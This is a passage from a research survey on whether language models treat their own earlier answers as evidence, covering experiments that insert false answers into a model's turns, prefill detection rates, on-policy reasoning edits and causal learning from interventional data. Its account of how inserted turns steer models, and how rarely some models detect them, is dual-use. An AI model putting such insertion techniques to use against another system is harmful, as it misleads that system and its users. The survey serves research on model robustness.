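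Carelessness does not explain everything either. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models difficult science questions with four options each, after inserting a randomly chosen wrong option as the model's earlier answer. If the error had merely made the models careless, about a third of their wrong answers would have matched the inserted one by chance. After two such turns, 45–87% matched it, and after ten, 75–99% did. The models also became more certain, although repeating an arbitrary answer adds no evidence for it. After ten turns, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters gave practically the same answer in all 50 attempts at a question.

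The inserted answer could have had this effect because the model believed it or because repetition made the words more likely. An experiment could separate these explanations by using facts that a model does not know, such as the birthplaces of obscure painters:

1. Measure the probability that the model gives to each possible town.
2. Have the model write a sentence that names one of them, and measure again.
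3. Repeat this with the same town in a sentence that is no evidence, such as the output of a program that prints random place names.
4. Repeat it with the same town in a quotation from a reliable reference book.
5. In a separate run, insert obvious slips on other subjects and see whether unrelated answers get worse.

If a model treats its own guess as knowledge, the probability should rise almost as much in step 2 as in step 4, but should not rise in step 3. If words merely strengthen their associations, it should rise in all three steps. If the model is imitating a careless writer, the probability should not rise in step 2, where the text contains no visible mistake, but the answers in step 5 should be worse.

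Nam and colleagues carried out part of such a comparison with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the newest models. They presented an error either as the model's own earlier answer or as the user's suggestion. The first two rows show the average fall in accuracy, and the last shows how often a model abandoned its usual view of a controversial claim:

| Test | Error in the model's earlier answers | Error in the user's message |
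|---|---|---|
| Coding | 36% | 45% |
| Spatial reasoning | 37% | 39% |
| Change of view | 28% | 18% |

On problems with a right answer, the models followed their supposed earlier answers nearly as much as they followed the user. One would expect this if they made little distinction between the two sources, but the comparison is uneven. In the coding test, for instance, the model's supposed error appeared in five earlier turns and the user's only once. The test also lacks an informed speaker, because a user who says "I think the answer is 12" doesn't necessarily know more than the model.

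### Own words and inserted words

All of these insertions have the same weakness. The model did not write the text that the researchers attributed to it, and if it can tell, it may react differently than it would to a real mistake of its own. This matters most when the researchers write the sentence by hand. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning with a first-person sentence saying that its second choice of move was the correct one. The agent always switched to that move when it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 95% or more. Control tests with neutral sentences of a similar form indicate that the content of the sentence caused most of the change. But the experiment can't show how the agent would treat a sentence it had come up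 with itself.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way round this. The method keeps a model's reasoning up to a certain point and has the model write many versions of the next sentence. A program that compares sentences by meaning then picks out the versions that express the desired idea, such as doubt about a plan, and the model continues from there. The paper calls such an edit "on-policy" because the model could plausibly have produced it at that point. An "off-policy" edit is a sentence written by a person, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. In a test of self-delusion, sampling the guess this way would rule out unfamiliar wording as the cause of the result. The method works only if the model produces the desired idea at least occasionally.

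Models can indeed tell the difference to some extent. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models answer the same 20 questions and then had each model read all the answers. At every point they measured how uncertain the reader was about the next piece of text:

H = −Σ p × ln p

where the sum runs over everything that could come next and p is the probability the model gives it. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Llama 3.1 70B did not show it before its chat training, when it had only learned to predict text.

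Chat models can also report an insertion when asked. G. and Lindsey told Llama to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and later asked whether someone else had written that opening. Across five such topics, Llama gave "yes" a probability between 56% and 99%. When they replaced its stored processing of the question with that of a question about haggis, the probability fell to 16% for one topic and below 1% for the others. The model had evidently compared the answer with what it had planned to say after reading the question. This ability is far from complete in commercial models. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang and Mahajan (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 detected only 9% to 35% of inserted answers that went against its preferences.

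A model has to recognise its own words before it can treat them as interventions. It should also give less weight to its own guess than to the same statement from someone who knows. G. and Lindsey found that models become more certain of what comes next after their own text. This doesn't show that models give their own guesses less weight, and it could simply mean that their own style is easy for them to predict.

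### What speaker markers could teach

In chat formats, a marker opens each speaker's turn. A model could therefore learn to read the same sentence differently after the user's marker than after its own, much as Ortega and colleagues recommend separate symbols for a model's actions and observations. Whether it learns this depends on who wrote the text after the model's marker during training.

If experts wrote the assistant's turns, the model learns the wrong lesson from the marker. In the painter example, the town named in the assistant's turn would be right 90% of the time, so the model would learn to trust it. If the model wrote the answers, the town would be right only 10% of the time. But the model can learn that its own answers are usually wrong only if something later in the text depends on the truth, such as a user's correction or a search result, and if training rewards it for taking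 that into account. As G. and Lindsey point out, developers usually train a chat model only on the assistant's turns, so it gets no practice in predicting the user's correction.

Reinforcement learning can indirectly teach a model not to rely on its own unchecked guesses. A thinking model writes a long series of steps before it answers, and during training it earns a reward only if the answer is right. Reasoning that builds on an unchecked guess fails more often, so training should favour reasoning that returns to the facts in the prompt. This could explain why errors in their history did not affect the thinking models in the running-total task, though Sinha and colleagues did not test this explanation.

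A model can learn to recognise its own text without being trained on text it is currently producing. G. and Lindsey compared versions of the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. The version trained only to predict text did not respond differently to its own answers. After supervised training on example conversations, the model was less uncertain when reading its own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between pairs of answers extended the effect to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. The supervised and preference training did not use text that the model was producing at the time.

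Training a model on its own output can also worsen self-delusion if nothing marks the output as the model's own. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on web pages that include its own writing will only confirm its delusions. Better performance does not prove that a model is free of self-delusion. The language agents that tried alternative actions and the models that Yang and colleagues trained on corrections of their own reasoning both improved, but neither experiment tested for it.

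Nam and colleagues tested a way to reduce models' tendency to follow earlier answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gave little protection. They then inserted random wrong answers into the training conversations and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. On a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, with three mistaken earlier turns in the input, Qwen2.5 3B scored 40% before training, 48.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 69% after training with the inserted errors. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy was 43% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning when the errors were in the model's turns and 60% higher when they were in the user's.

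The inserted answers were wrong in testing as well as in training, so the models may partly have learned to reject any answer they found. To teach a model that its earlier guess is not evidence, the inserted answers would have to be random, and so sometimes right. The gains also did not reliably carry over to conversations where the model made several attempts of its own. Nam and colleagues explain that a model that ignores a bad answer regains only its original ability, which may not be enough to solve the problem.

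### More interventions in the training data

If language models learn too much from correlations, an obvious remedy is to train them on more results of interventions. Xun (*Evidence-Type Competition*, July 2026) tested this by training small transformers from scratch on artificial worlds, each with 5 to 12 variables and randomly chosen causal links. Each example contained four records from a world and a question about the value of one variable, Y, given another, X. Xun varied the share of interventional examples, in which X had been set from outside rather than merely observed, from 0 to 100%.

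In the test worlds, raising X raised Y, but a hidden confounder made high values of X go with low values of Y in the records. A model that copied the correlation would therefore get the direction wrong. The results were:

| Share of interventional examples | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

More interventional data did not steadily improve the results, and Xun attributes the initial 0.5 to blind guessing. The models did learn something, because the size of the change they predicted in Y rose from 0.169 to 0.384, but they took the direction of that change from the records in their input.

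In all of these tests, the four records were purely observational, so more training could not have made them sufficient. The models' rule was also reasonable, because only a few pairs of variables in each world had a hidden confounder, and for most of the others the correlation pointed the right way. But Xun had chosen test worlds in which the correlation did not point the right way.

The next experiment kept the share of interventional examples at 100% and changed the kind of record that came with the question, both in training and in 50 test worlds:

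| Records that came with the question | Correct | No clear effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four reversals in the last row are about what chance would produce, because the records are so noisy that even a perfect predictor would get the direction wrong in 9% of worlds. The model used interventions well when its input contained nothing else, much as Chinchilla used the test results in its prompt. Observations in the same input made its predictions worse. When Xun removed them at test time from the input of the model trained on mixed records, its average prediction went from slightly in the wrong direction to 56% of the true effect. On a set of 37 worlds, the same model found the right direction in 31 with one observational record in the input, 22 with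 two and 17 with four.

An agent's input often contains the same mixture, with web pages that report correlations next to the results of the agent's own tests. It is uncertain whether the correlations would outweigh the test results there too, because Xun's main model had only 26 million parameters and was not trained on ordinary language. A version with 930 million parameters still reversed the direction in 14 of 44 worlds with mixed records, compared with 3 of 50 with interventions only, but its predictions were much weaker overall. The sweep from 0 to 100% seems to have used only ten test worlds per setting, so a difference of 0.1 may reflect a single world.

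Xun found another flaw in the training worlds by using problems adapted from CLadder, a separate test of causal reasoning. Every effect in training had been positive, and the models predicted a positive effect in 96% of the cases where the true effect was negative. Retraining with effects of both signs corrected this in the artificial worlds for the model that read only interventions, but the bias remained on the CLadder problems. None of these models chose its own interventions, so the results show how well a model interprets other people's experiments, not whether it misinterprets its own actions.
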